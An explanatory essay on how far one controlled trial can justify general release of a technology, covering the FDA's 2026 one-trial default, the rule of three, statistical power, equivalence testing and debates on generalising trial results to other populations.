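# What a Single Controlled Trial Can Justify About Releasing a Whole Technology

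## How technologies are tested before general release

A regulator deciding on the general release of a new technology often has the result of only one trial. Suppose a company develops a new antibiotic for bladder infections. It recruits 1,000 women aged 18 to 50 at ten city clinics, randomly assigns half to the new drug and half to the usual one, and checks on everyone after four weeks. The new drug cures 450 of its 500 patients, the usual one cures 400 of its 500, and nobody has a serious reaction. Several million people a year catch this kind of infection, and once the regulator approves the drug, any doctor in the country can prescribe it to any of them. Regulators of medicines, crops and vehicles all face similar decisions.

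In the United States, one trial is now the normal basis for approving a medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to expect two, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from a related disease. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) covers every novel drug approved between 2016 and 2024 and finds that from 2017 approvals were most often based on a single study. In February 2026, two FDA leaders, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that one sound trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. The agency followed in June with draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft is not binding, but the law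 firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the FDA may now have to justify any demand for a second trial.

There are good reasons to decide on a single trial. Prasad and Makary say a large trial can cost 30 to 150 million dollars and take years. Repeating one is also sometimes hard to defend. After a well-run trial has shown a substantial fall in deaths, a second would mean withholding the drug from half of a new group of patients. Kaplan worries that fewer studies mean weaker evidence. Prasad and Makary answer that two trials with a poor comparison group, or too few patients, can mislead as easily as one. They are right, but the dispute is mostly about how sure anyone can be that a drug works, and the decision to release it also depends on several other things that the number of trials does not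 settle.

### Trials, pilots and gates

A *controlled trial* compares a group that gets the technology with a similar group that does not. Without the comparison, researchers could not tell whether the technology caused a change, since some infections clear up untreated and patients who expect to feel better often report that they do. Researchers usually make the groups similar by assigning people to them by chance, which is called randomisation.

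A *contained trial* tests a technology behind barriers meant to stop it affecting anything outside, such as in a greenhouse, on a fenced test track, or on a computer with no internet connection. The barriers limit the damage if the technology proves harmful. They don't help establish what caused the trial's results, so a contained trial is not necessarily a controlled one.

In a *pilot*, a limited number of people or places use the technology for real before wider release. *General release* makes it available to anyone the law allows, without the limits of a trial or pilot. *Staged release* moves from a pilot to general release in steps, each larger than the last and conditional on the results of the one before. A *go/no-go gate* is a decision point between two steps where the developer must produce specified evidence before going further. The FDA puts the burden of proof on the maker. According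 to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), the maker must demonstrate safety and efficacy at "approval gates" before testing a product on humans and before selling it. Releasing in steps only slows the release unless someone has written down in advance what result would stop it.

A trial has *internal validity* if it gives the right answer for the people, places and conditions in it, and *external validity* if that answer also holds for other people, places and conditions. Suppose researchers give half of a group of programmers an AI assistant and time everyone's work. If some of the other half use an AI anyway, the measured difference shrinks and the trial loses internal validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such contamination among the hazards of these trials, along with updates to the model during the trial.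 If everyone follows the rules, but all the programmers already use AI daily and the tasks are short and artificial, the trial keeps its internal validity but its external validity is in doubt.

Randomisation does not guarantee internal validity. The FDA gives the example of a randomised trial in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving which drug, but a very large number of patients drop out. If those who leave differ from those who stay, the groups are no longer similar, and the agency may refuse to count the trial at all.

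### Stages in four fields

Medicines have the most settled testing sequence. The developer tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, applies to begin human trials, and then runs those trials in numbered phases. The figures below come from the federal rule, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, and from FDA's public guide, *Step 3*, which still includes the older expectation of two large controlled trials.

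| Phase | People | Usual length | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | How does the body handle the drug, and what dose can people tolerate? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs that it works against the disease, and what are the common short-term side effects? |
| 3 | About 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? |
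| 4, after approval | Several thousand | Varies | What further harms appear in ordinary use? |

By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs that enter phase 1 get past it, a third of those get past phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder get past phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred get through all three phases. The failures in phase 3 show why releasing on early results is risky, because those drugs had all looked promising enough in phase 2 to justify a much larger trial.

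The stages of testing for genetically modified (GM) crops differ mainly in containment. Breeders start in the laboratory and greenhouse, then run field trials on small plots with measures to limit the spread of pollen and seed, and only then sell the seed. Containment matters more than trial size because plants reproduce, so a flawed variety may keep growing after the trial ends. For this reason, the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) allows developers to reduce containment and increase scale only step by step.

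Public programmes typically start with a pilot in a few districts before expanding to the whole country. If a government testing a cash grant or a new way of teaching reading chooses the pilot districts by lot and compares them with the rest, the pilot is also a controlled trial. If it uses districts that volunteer, the programme's effect is hard to separate from other differences between those districts and the rest.

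Self-driving taxis are tested in simulation and on closed tracks, then on public streets with a human safety driver, and then without one, first in a few neighbourhoods and later across whole cities. These tests usually have no control group. Companies and regulators instead compare the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, which in drug testing would count as an external control. The FDA warns that such comparisons often have a high potential for bias, because the two groups can differ in ways unrelated to the treatment. It gives them weight only when the groups are very similar, the outcome is objective and measured the same way in both, and the effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. Self-driving taxis are hard to compare with human drivers because the two differ in which roads they use, what weather they drive in and which minor crashes get reported.

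Developers of *frontier AI models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, commonly test a model in-house and with some outside evaluators, then give limited access to chosen customers or researchers, and then release it to the public. Some skip the limited release. In the early tests, evaluators mostly examine the model by itself, scoring its answers to fixed questions or trying to provoke it into misbehaving. Trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not are rarer. In the United States the developer decides when to move to the next stage, although the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2023 that regulators should be able to block a model before it reaches the market. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), it cannot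 recall the copies other people have made.

### Four inferences in one decision

Whatever the field, a regulator who approves general release on the strength of one trial is drawing four separate inferences from it.

A trial estimates a drug's true effect from a sample of people, and chance alone can make a useless drug look good or a harmful one look safe. Regulators commonly accept a 2.5% risk that a drug with no effect will pass. Prasad and Makary use this figure to explain the old two-trial rule. Of 10,000 inert substances, about 250 would pass one trial by luck, and only 2.5% of those, about 6, would also pass a second. They think this difference matters less now because companies usually know a good deal about how a drug acts before paying for a large trial. In its draft, the FDA still cautions that the 2.5% threshold may be too lax for a single trial when scientists poorly understand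 the disease or how the drug acts.

A second trial identical to the first guards against a chance result but not against a flaw that both share. The FDA therefore finds two trials of different design more persuasive. It gives the example of a diabetes drug tested once in people who rely on diet and exercise, and again in people already taking two or three other drugs. This pair of trials also covers more of the patients who would take the drug after approval.

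A trial tests a drug on particular people, in particular places and with particular care, but approval applies more widely, so the results need to hold in other settings. When a single trial must provide most of the evidence, the FDA expects it to enrol a broad population at several sites, include enough American patients, and use a comparison treatment that reflects current practice. The FDA may recommend another trial if the drug would be used by people older or younger than those in the first.

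A small, short trial can miss two kinds of harm that appear when a technology is used widely and for a long time. The first is harm that takes time to develop. For medicines that people take for long periods, the guideline of the ICH, a body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, treats 300 to 600 patients as usually enough to observe delayed reactions that affect between 0.5% and 5% of users. It also describes a smaller group of 100 patients followed for at least a year. If a reaction affects one patient in a hundred during that year, there is a 37% chance that a group of 100 will include no case. The second kind of harm comes from a *scale effect*, which depends on how many others use the technology. For example, a network failure that stalls a thousand robotaxis at once can block a city, though a single stalled robotaxi is only a nuisance. A small trial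 cannot reveal a scale effect, however carefully it is run, because the effect does not exist until use is widespread.

The remaining inference is from one product to its class. A *technology class* is a group of products that regulators or the public judge together, such as herbicide-tolerant crops, statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) or frontier AI models. Drug regulators often reason from the class to the product. The FDA may count trials of approved drugs as confirmatory evidence for a new drug of the same class. It first considers how similar the drugs' mechanisms are, whether the trials measured similar outcomes, how consistent the effects were and how many approved drugs the class contains. Reasoning from one product to the whole class starts with much less evidence, because a single product cannot show whether effects are consistent across the class. *Principles and Guidelines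 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as informative about one configuration, not as evidence about AI in general.

Writers on method often group the last three inferences under external validity, which in its broad sense covers changes of people, setting, treatment and outcome. Separating them is useful in a release decision because each needs different evidence. Testing at more varied sites helps with setting but will not make a harm appear sooner, and ten years of data on one product may be little help in judging its competitors.

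In the antibiotic trial, the cure rate was 90% with the new drug and 80% in the comparison group. A standard calculation puts the drug's true advantage for patients like these between about 6 and 14 percentage points, with 95% confidence, so the regulator can be fairly sure that it cures more of them. The trial gives weaker evidence of safety, because seeing no serious reactions among 500 people is still compatible with a true rate of about six in a thousand.

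The trial does not help with the remaining questions. It included no men, children or people over 50, and the bacteria in a rural hospital may differ from those in the trial's ten city clinics. Bacteria tend to become resistant to an antibiotic as more people take it, so a drug that cures 90% of patients in a four-week trial may cure fewer once millions have used it. No one in the trial took the rival antibiotic that attacks bacteria in the same way and might be harder on the kidneys. If the maker had recruited 10,000 women instead of 1,000 and found the same cure rates, the range for the drug's advantage would have narrowed to between about 9 and 11 percentage points, but the regulator would know no more about men, resistance or the rival drug.

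## What the numbers in one trial can show

### When no harm occurs

None of the 500 patients who took the new antibiotic had a serious reaction, but the true rate could still be as high as six in a thousand. That limit comes from a short calculation. Suppose the drug causes a serious reaction in a fraction p of the people who take it. Each patient then has a chance of 1 − p of escaping one. If the patients are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them escape is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The higher p is, the less likely a trial without a single case becomes, and statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

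(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If no harm occurs in n independent uses, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n.

| Independent uses without harm | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Harms the limit still allows among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
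| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

The limit is the highest rate of harm that the trial cannot rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. A drug that has harmed none of 3,000 people may never harm anybody, but the regulator cannot rule out 1,000 serious reactions among the first million users. The limit is often higher than the size of a trial suggests, because some patients don't receive the new drug. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients may give half of them the comparison treatment, so only 1,500 could have reacted to the new drug and the limit is 2,000 per million. If one of those 1,500 has a serious reaction, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 3,200 per million.

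Whether 2,000 serious reactions per million is acceptable depends on how much the drug helps everyone else. In its 2026 draft guidance, the FDA says a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit, so a limit that is reasonable for a cancer drug could be far too loose for an acne cream. The rule can also help decide how fast to expand a staged release, since a clean record at one stage can be used to estimate the most harm the next could do.

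The calculation assumes that the patients are independent, and often they are not. A contaminated batch of a drug can harm everyone who receives it, and the doctors at one hospital may all overlook the same symptom. Goedhart, van der Voet and colleagues (2014), in *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms*, give a correction for a similar problem in crop trials, where researchers count how many of the n plants in a plot have a certain insect on them. If insects are likelier to be on one plant when they are on its neighbours, the variance of that count grows by a factor of

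1 + (n − 1)φ

where φ measures how alike the plants in a plot are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they all have the insect or none do.

Suppose a drug trial gives the new drug to 3,000 patients at 30 hospitals, 100 in each, and φ is only 0.05. The factor is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so for estimating how common a reaction is, the 3,000 patients give about as much information as 500 independent ones. Less information is lost when nobody has reacted, but under the same statistical model the upper limit still rises from 0.1% to about 0.28%. If φ were 1, the trial would amount to 30 observations, one per hospital, and the limit would be about 10%. Tests of software can come close to this extreme. A fault in the program that every robotaxi runs may depend on a condition that none of 100,000 trips met, and a safety benchmark for an AI model has fewer independent tests than questions if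 many of the questions are rewordings of each other.

### Power

The rule of three suits harms that almost never happen without the technology, because even one case then stands out. Many other harms happen without it too. Older people have heart attacks whether or not they take a new drug, so researchers have to compare the number of heart attacks in the two groups. Whether they notice an increase depends on the trial's *power*, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

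Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year without a drug and 1.2% have one with it. Researchers would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Now suppose a second drug causes a distinctive reaction in 0.2% of patients, and that this reaction never occurs otherwise. If 1,500 people took the drug, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Both drugs would harm 2,000 people per million, but an ordinary phase 3 trial would have a good chance of revealing the distinctive reaction and not the extra heart attacks.

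Field trials of GM crops have the same difficulty, because insect numbers vary greatly from plot to plot for reasons unrelated to the crop. In *Environmental Effects of Transgenic Plants* (2002), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, used published counts of the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars eat maize. Although the corn borer is a pest, the council used it to model accidental harm to other insects. The counts came from three environments, with four replicates of each. From the variation among those replicates, the council calculated that researchers could detect a twofold difference in density with 10 replicates but would need 134 to detect a 10% difference.

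Breeders do sometimes run that many trials. The National Research Council describes a new corn variety that yields 5 bushels an acre more than the usual 150 or so, a gain of about 3%. Proving such a gain takes hundreds of trials, which seed companies run because the gain would bring in an extra $5,000 on a 500-acre farm at the corn prices of the time. According to the council, nobody will run hundreds of field trials to look for an environmental risk before a crop goes on sale. Yet in the council's example, a 10% difference in survival could decide whether an endangered species recovers or goes extinct.

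Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 500 patients in each group, the antibiotic trial had about a 99% chance of detecting a true advantage of 10 percentage points, a 55% chance of detecting 5 points and a 12% chance of detecting 2. The measured advantage had to be nearly 5 points to be significant. If the drug's true advantage were 2 points, the trial would probably not have reached significance, and if it had done so by luck, it would have overstated the benefit more than twofold.

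### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

A trial with little power will usually end without a significant difference, whether or not the technology does harm. By the council's figures, a field trial with four replicates could easily fail to detect that a crop halves the number of some insect. A report of no significant effect would then be true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that there was no effect.

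Goedhart and colleagues looked at 33 field studies, published between 1992 and 2005, of whether insect-resistant GM crops affected the predators and parasites that keep pests down. None reported a prospective power analysis, which calculates, before an experiment, how large an effect it could detect. Many of the studies had only three or four replicates. The list deliberately included the earliest experiments and was not meant to be complete, so it may not represent later work. The European Food Safety Authority now asks for prospective power analyses in its guidance.

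A missing power analysis does not prove that a study was too small. One of the 33 studies covered eight locations in its first year and three in its second, with three GM varieties and counts from 15 to 20 plants in every plot. It found no significant difference between the GM maize and its conventional counterpart. But it did not report what size of difference it could have detected, and Goedhart and colleagues tried and failed to judge this from the published data. A regulator could not tell from the study whether it ruled out a 10% fall in ladybirds or only an 80% one.

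An *equivalence test* avoids this problem by changing the starting assumption. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that the GM crop and its counterpart have the same effect and look for evidence against this. In an equivalence test, they assume that the effects differ by more than a stated amount, called the limit of concern, and the crop passes only if the data show that the difference is smaller. Researchers can use one confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, for both tests. They have found a difference if the interval excludes zero, and they have shown equivalence if the whole interval lies within the limit of concern.

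Suppose a regulator will tolerate a change of up to 25% in the number of ladybirds. In a small trial, the estimated change is −5%, with an interval from −45% to +60%. The difference is not significant, but the crop fails the equivalence test because their number may have fallen by almost half. In a much larger trial, the estimated change is also −5%, but the interval is from −9% to −1%. The difference is now significant, and the crop passes because even a 9% fall is well within the regulator's limit.

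The choice of test therefore affects whether a developer benefits from a poor experiment. If regulators accept a lack of significant difference as reassurance, a small, noisy trial is the easiest way to get it. With an equivalence test, the same trial will probably fail, so the developer has to run enough replicates. Goedhart and colleagues consider this the method's advantage because it puts the burden on those who want to demonstrate safety.

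Equivalence testing still depends on someone choosing a sensible limit of concern. A regulator who allowed a 60% fall would approve crops that halve the number of ladybirds. One option is to plant several existing varieties in the same trial and base the limit on how much they differ. The simulation by Goedhart and colleagues allows for this. Such a limit keeps a new crop within the range that farmers already produce by switching varieties, but it does not establish that the whole range is harmless.

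Drug developers use a one-sided version, the *non-inferiority trial*, to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The FDA points out that if the two drugs perform equally well in such a trial, both may have worked, or neither may have. The agency therefore trusts these trials most when the older drug has shown a large and consistent effect in earlier trials with similar patients.

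### One positive trial or two

In judging benefit, regulators mostly worry about the opposite mistake, accepting an effect that does not exist. Requiring a second trial cuts a useless drug's chance of passing from 2.5% to 0.0625% (0.025 × 0.025). Prasad and Makary give these chances as 250 and 6 in 10,000.

These figures describe how many useless drugs pass, but a regulator with a positive trial wants to know how likely the drug is to work. That depends on the share of tested drugs that work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has 90% power. Then 90 of the working drugs pass. Of the 900 that do not work, 2.5% pass by luck, which is about 22. Of the 112 drugs that pass, 90, or 80%, work. If all 112 go through a second trial, 81 of the working drugs pass again and on average less than one of the others does. A drug with two positive trials is therefore about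 99% likely to work.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Chance that a drug works after one positive trial | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 93% |
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Requiring a second trial also deprives patients of some drugs that work. In the example with 100 working drugs, requiring two positive trials rejects 19 of them by bad luck instead of 10. The second trial therefore keeps out about 22 useless drugs but also 9 useful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist.

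The 30% row may be about right for a typical drug in phase 3. According to the FDA's public figures, 25 to 30% of the drugs that enter phase 3 get past it. If the rest failed because they did not work, apart from the few that were unlucky, then around 30% of the drugs that enter phase 3 work. The true share is probably a little higher, since some drugs fail because they are unsafe or because the company runs out of money. At 30%, if a regulator approved each drug after one positive trial, roughly one in sixteen approved drugs would not work.

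The share can be far lower for a disease that scientists barely understand, which is why the FDA warns about the 2.5% threshold. A regulator can address this by setting a stricter threshold for the first trial instead of asking for a second. One trial at 0.0625% gives the same protection against luck as two at 2.5%. It would need nearly twice as many patients to keep its 90% power, so the company would save little on recruitment compared with running two trials, although it would have only one to organise.

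Large trials often meet this standard anyway. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA commissioner Robert Califf said that many of the heart trials he had worked on essentially satisfied the two-trial criteria by themselves. The antibiotic trial would too, since a useless drug would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of beating the usual one by 10 points.

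### The FDA's one-trial default

Prasad and Makary argue that modern drugs start from a higher row of the table than drugs did in the 1960s, when the FDA adopted the two-trial standard. Companies now know more about how a drug acts, and they can check whether it changes blood chemistry and other early signs before they measure survival. Their best example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the evidence of blood counts. Scientists understood its mechanism well, and its effect was so large that death rates in national cancer statistics fell markedly as doctors adopted it.

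Prasad and Makary also expect the change to improve trials. FDA reviewers have limited time, so with only one trial to study, they can pay more attention to whether it uses an up-to-date comparison treatment and measures something that matters to patients. They add that the old standard did not stop the FDA from approving drugs that later turned out to be unsafe or ineffective.

The argument from mechanism holds for imatinib but is weaker for drugs in general. Nearly every drug that reaches phase 3 has a plausible mechanism and encouraging phase 2 results, and most still fail. Knowing how a drug acts may well raise the chance that it works from 10% to 30%, which makes one positive trial much more convincing, but the phase 3 failure rate suggests it seldom raises that chance much further.

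The policy therefore depends heavily on what the FDA accepts as confirmatory evidence. Prasad and Makary list a broad range, including animal studies, trials of similar drugs and data from ordinary medical practice. The FDA is more demanding in the June draft, which describes two main routes.

On the first route, an ordinary positive trial needs strong confirmatory evidence, generally from other controlled trials. For example, a company that wants to sell a cancer drug as a first treatment could point to earlier trials in patients whose cancer had resisted other treatments. On the second route, the company has no such evidence, so the trial has to be highly persuasive by itself. It should measure an outcome such as death or irreversible damage, lose track of few patients, and show broadly similar results across age groups, regions and stages of the disease. If it does, the early studies that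 justified running it may be enough confirmation.

This second route risks counting evidence twice. If a regulator uses early studies to put a drug's chance of working at 30% rather than 10%, and chooses the row of the table accordingly, those studies cannot also count as new evidence for the trial's result. The trial itself has to guard against a lucky result, so the FDA would need to hold companies to a strict threshold whenever the early evidence is thin.

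The draft also allows weaker confirmation for severe or rare diseases, especially those with no good treatment. If a single faulty gene causes a disease, laboratory evidence that a drug corrects the fault may be enough. If a trial shows that patients live much longer on a drug, the company may support the result with records of how soon untreated patients usually die. These records would help rule out the possibility that the comparison group did badly by chance. The FDA explains that many of these patients would accept less certainty in return for earlier treatment.

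Most critics in February objected less to the statistics than to how the policy was announced. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, complained to Al-Faruque that two officials had changed the agency's main standard in a two-page opinion piece, without publishing the data behind the decision or saying whom they had consulted. He also wondered whether regulators in other countries would lower their standards in response. Richard Pazdur, who had run the FDA's cancer centre for many years, had said a week earlier that the one-trial plan was one of his reasons for leaving the agency. Califf found the factors Prasad and Makary listed reasonable but thought the article was too short to explain a policy. He noted that it gave no details of the promised monitoring of drugs after approval.

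Others doubted that much would change. According to the consultancy AgencyIQ, cited in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, 66% of new drugs in 2024 relied on one trial. In the same article, Kristen Hege, a former cancer research executive at Bristol Myers Squibb, said she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expected the FDA to keep asking for two trials in common diseases. He thought the main change was that the FDA now has to make the argument instead of the company.

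If Grossman is wrong about common diseases, the policy will make the most difference there, because cancer and rare-disease drugs already relied on single trials. An analyst quoted by the trade publication BioPharma Dive named psychiatry, immunology and cardiology among the fields that could benefit. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA oncology director, told BioSpace that regulators had traditionally wanted two trials in such fields because so many more people take the drugs. She said that even one large trial in diabetes or high cholesterol might not reveal all the benefits and risks.

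The rule of three supports her point. Suppose a company used to run two trials with 1,500 people on the new drug in each, and now runs one. If nobody on the drug has a serious reaction, the upper limit on the rate of such reactions rises from 1,000 per million users to 2,000. For a cancer that affects 5,000 people a year, the difference is at most 5 extra cases a year, which would hardly justify delaying a drug that saves lives. For a cholesterol drug with 10 million users, it is up to 10,000 extra cases. The second trial was meant to guard against false claims of benefit, but it also doubled the number of people in whom a rare harm could show up. Laboratory evidence of effectiveness does not make up for testing the drug on fewer people.

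The FDA accepts part of this in the draft. It says that a trial large enough to prove that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe, and that the company may then need a larger, longer or additional trial. The new default will reduce safety only slightly if reviewers apply that advice firmly to drugs for common diseases. But if they treat one trial as enough to show both that a drug works and that it is safe, much of the work of detecting harms will be left to monitoring after approval, when the public is already taking the drug.

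The policy has so far remained in place, though the people who announced it have left. Makary resigned in May 2026, and two weeks later Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil* reported that his reforms would stay. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, the draft that followed in June formally makes one trial the default but mostly describes what the FDA already did.

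In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, backtracked on policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The one-trial default no longer depended on an article, because the FDA had already included it in its June draft guidance.

Public comment on the draft closed on 22 September (AMR.Solutions, *FDA substantial effectiveness guidance and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper*, 2026), and no final version seems to have followed by early December. Diamantas has now resigned as well, effective 4 December, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will take over as acting commissioner. Companies are meanwhile planning around the new standard. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a column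 published on 3 December, advises them on organising drug supplies for a single decisive trial.

A phase 3 trial that starts now may take up to four years, and the officials who judge it may have different views from those who proposed the default. Singh advised in February that a company with the money for two trials and the FDA's agreement to them should carry on with both.

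## Whether the result holds for other people and places

Suppose the antibiotic trial was right about the people in it, and the new drug cures ten more in every hundred women aged 18 to 50 at city clinics. Approval would also let a village doctor prescribe it to a man of 75. To predict how well it would work for him, the regulator must either assume the effect is the same for everyone or adjust the trial's result for the ways he differs from those women.

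### Adjusting a result for a different population

The usual adjustment is *reweighting*. Researchers divide the trial's participants into groups, such as age bands, and measure the effect in each. They then average those effects using each group's share of the new population, called the target, instead of its share of the trial:

effect in the target = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target)

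*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) describes a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. Researchers can estimate the effect in New York without a second trial by combining the effect the trial found at each age with statistics on the ages of New Yorkers.

Reweighting can change the sign of a result. Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 10 points in young people and lowers it by 5 in old people.

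| | Young | Old | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7 |
| Target | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 |

A regulator that saw only the trial's average would approve a treatment that leaves the target population slightly worse off, because the average effect is negative in any population where fewer than a third of people are young. If the regulator saw the effect in each group, it could approve the treatment for the young alone, and the average gain across the target population would be 3 points.

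The adjusted figure is less precise than the original. In a trial of 1,000 people, only 200 would be old, yet the result for the target depends mostly on those 200. The adjusted figure's margin of error would be about 60% wider than the original's, as if the trial had enrolled only 390 people. If the trial had enrolled no old people, there would be no effect for them to put into the formula. The antibiotic trial had no patients over 50, so reweighting its results cannot produce an estimate for a man of 75.

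The formula also assumes that the effect within each group is the same in both places. For example, 70-year-olds in New York must respond to the treatment as 70-year-olds in Los Angeles do. Pearl and Bareinboim show that whether this is reasonable depends on why the populations differ, and that statistics alone may not reveal the cause.

They imagine that the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Language skill does not affect how anyone responds to the treatment, but it tends to go with age, which does. If New Yorkers have different language skills, they may be older, and the effect there may differ. Or they may be the same age and have learned the language sooner, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged and reweighting would introduce an error. The same data fit both explanations. Researchers who group people by income or postcode run a similar risk,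 because income and postcode can stand in for diet, age or distance from a doctor. The formula also fails if the treatment changes the trait that defines the groups, as a drug might change blood pressure, so researchers should group people by traits they had before the trial began.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most writing on external validity lists threats, or things that could go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere. Listing threats looks more prudent than stating the assumptions under which a result would hold elsewhere, which invites attack. But a regulator can do more with an assumption. For example, a small laboratory study could check the assumption that people over 65 clear a drug from their blood as fast as younger people do.

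### Supporting conditions

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubt that researchers usually know enough to make these adjustments. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) explain that a cause generally has its effect only when other things, which they call support factors, are in place. For example, a television left on can burn down a house only if there are also things like faulty wiring and flammable material. The average effect in a trial depends on how common the support factors were among its participants, and they may be rarer or absent elsewhere. As Deaton and Cartwright (2018) put it in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, a trial shows that a treatment worked somewhere, and it takes much more evidence to conclude that "It will work here".

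Deaton and Cartwright give the example of conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families to send their children to school or take them to a clinic. These schemes work only if parents want the money and don't object to schooling, there is a school nearby with enough teachers, and an agency is willing to run the scheme properly. Many countries meet these conditions, so the payments have worked in many places. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates, collected by the economist Eva Vivalt, of how such payments affect school attendance. Twenty-five are positive, but the full set ranges from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. A government could be fairly confident that payments would raise attendance, but it would have little idea whether they would do so more cheaply than, say, free school meals.

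Repeating the trial does not necessarily show whether the result will hold elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright use Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that learns from long experience to expect food from the farmer every morning, until the morning he wrings its neck. A controlled trial would have supported the chicken's conclusion. If every repetition takes place where the support factors are present, another success reveals little about whether the treatment would work in a place that lacks them.

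Deaton and Cartwright also see limits to reweighting a trial's results to fit another population. Researchers have to identify and measure all the support factors that matter, and those factors have to vary within the trial. A trial run entirely in a cold climate, for example, cannot show how a treatment works in the tropics. The causes also have to operate in the same way in both places. Randomisation lets researchers measure an effect without understanding what produces it, but according to Deaton and Cartwright, that advantage disappears once anyone tries to use the result elsewhere.

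Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replied that to measure an effect without randomising, researchers must know why some people chose the treatment and others did not, and they may have no idea. To apply a result elsewhere, he argued, they must know how the trial's participants differ from other people, which is easier because researchers partly control whom they recruit. Deaton and Cartwright answered that researchers must also know that everything else relevant is similar.

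Pearl's argument is convincing when the target is the wider population from which a trial recruited. A drug company knows whom it turned away and can look up the ages of patients outside the trial. The argument is less convincing for a programme in a country where nobody has studied it, because the factor that matters may be something nobody thought to record, such as whether local officials come to work.

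### The reply from defenders of trials

Many defenders of randomised trials accept that results do not automatically hold for other people and places. Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, rejects some of Deaton and Cartwright's criticisms of randomisation but much prefers the half of their paper about generalising. The economist Guido Imbens (2018), in *Comments On*, is more worried that Deaton and Cartwright's paper could lead researchers away from randomised experiments and related methods, which he credits with making empirical economics far more credible than it was before the mid-1980s.

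*The Generalizability Puzzle*, an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers a more practical reply. Written by staff at J-PAL, an MIT research centre that runs and promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, it argues that policymakers should ask why a programme worked and whether the same reason would apply in the new place. In a trial in rural India, parents who took their children to mobile clinics received a kilogram of lentils at each vaccination and a set of metal plates when the course was complete. Full immunisation reached 39%, against 6% in villages with neither the clinics nor the gifts. Trials in several countries have found that small costs put people off preventive health care, so a gift that offsets the cost of the trip to the clinic might also work elsewhere, though lentils may be worth little to parents there.

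J-PAL's method has four steps: setting out each link in the explanation of why the programme worked, checking whether local conditions fit that explanation, assessing how strong the general evidence is for the change in behaviour, and checking whether anyone can deliver the programme locally. For a programme that gives parents gifts for vaccinating their children, parents must be able to reach a clinic and must not be strongly opposed to vaccines. Both conditions probably hold in a place where most children get their first vaccine but few finish the course.

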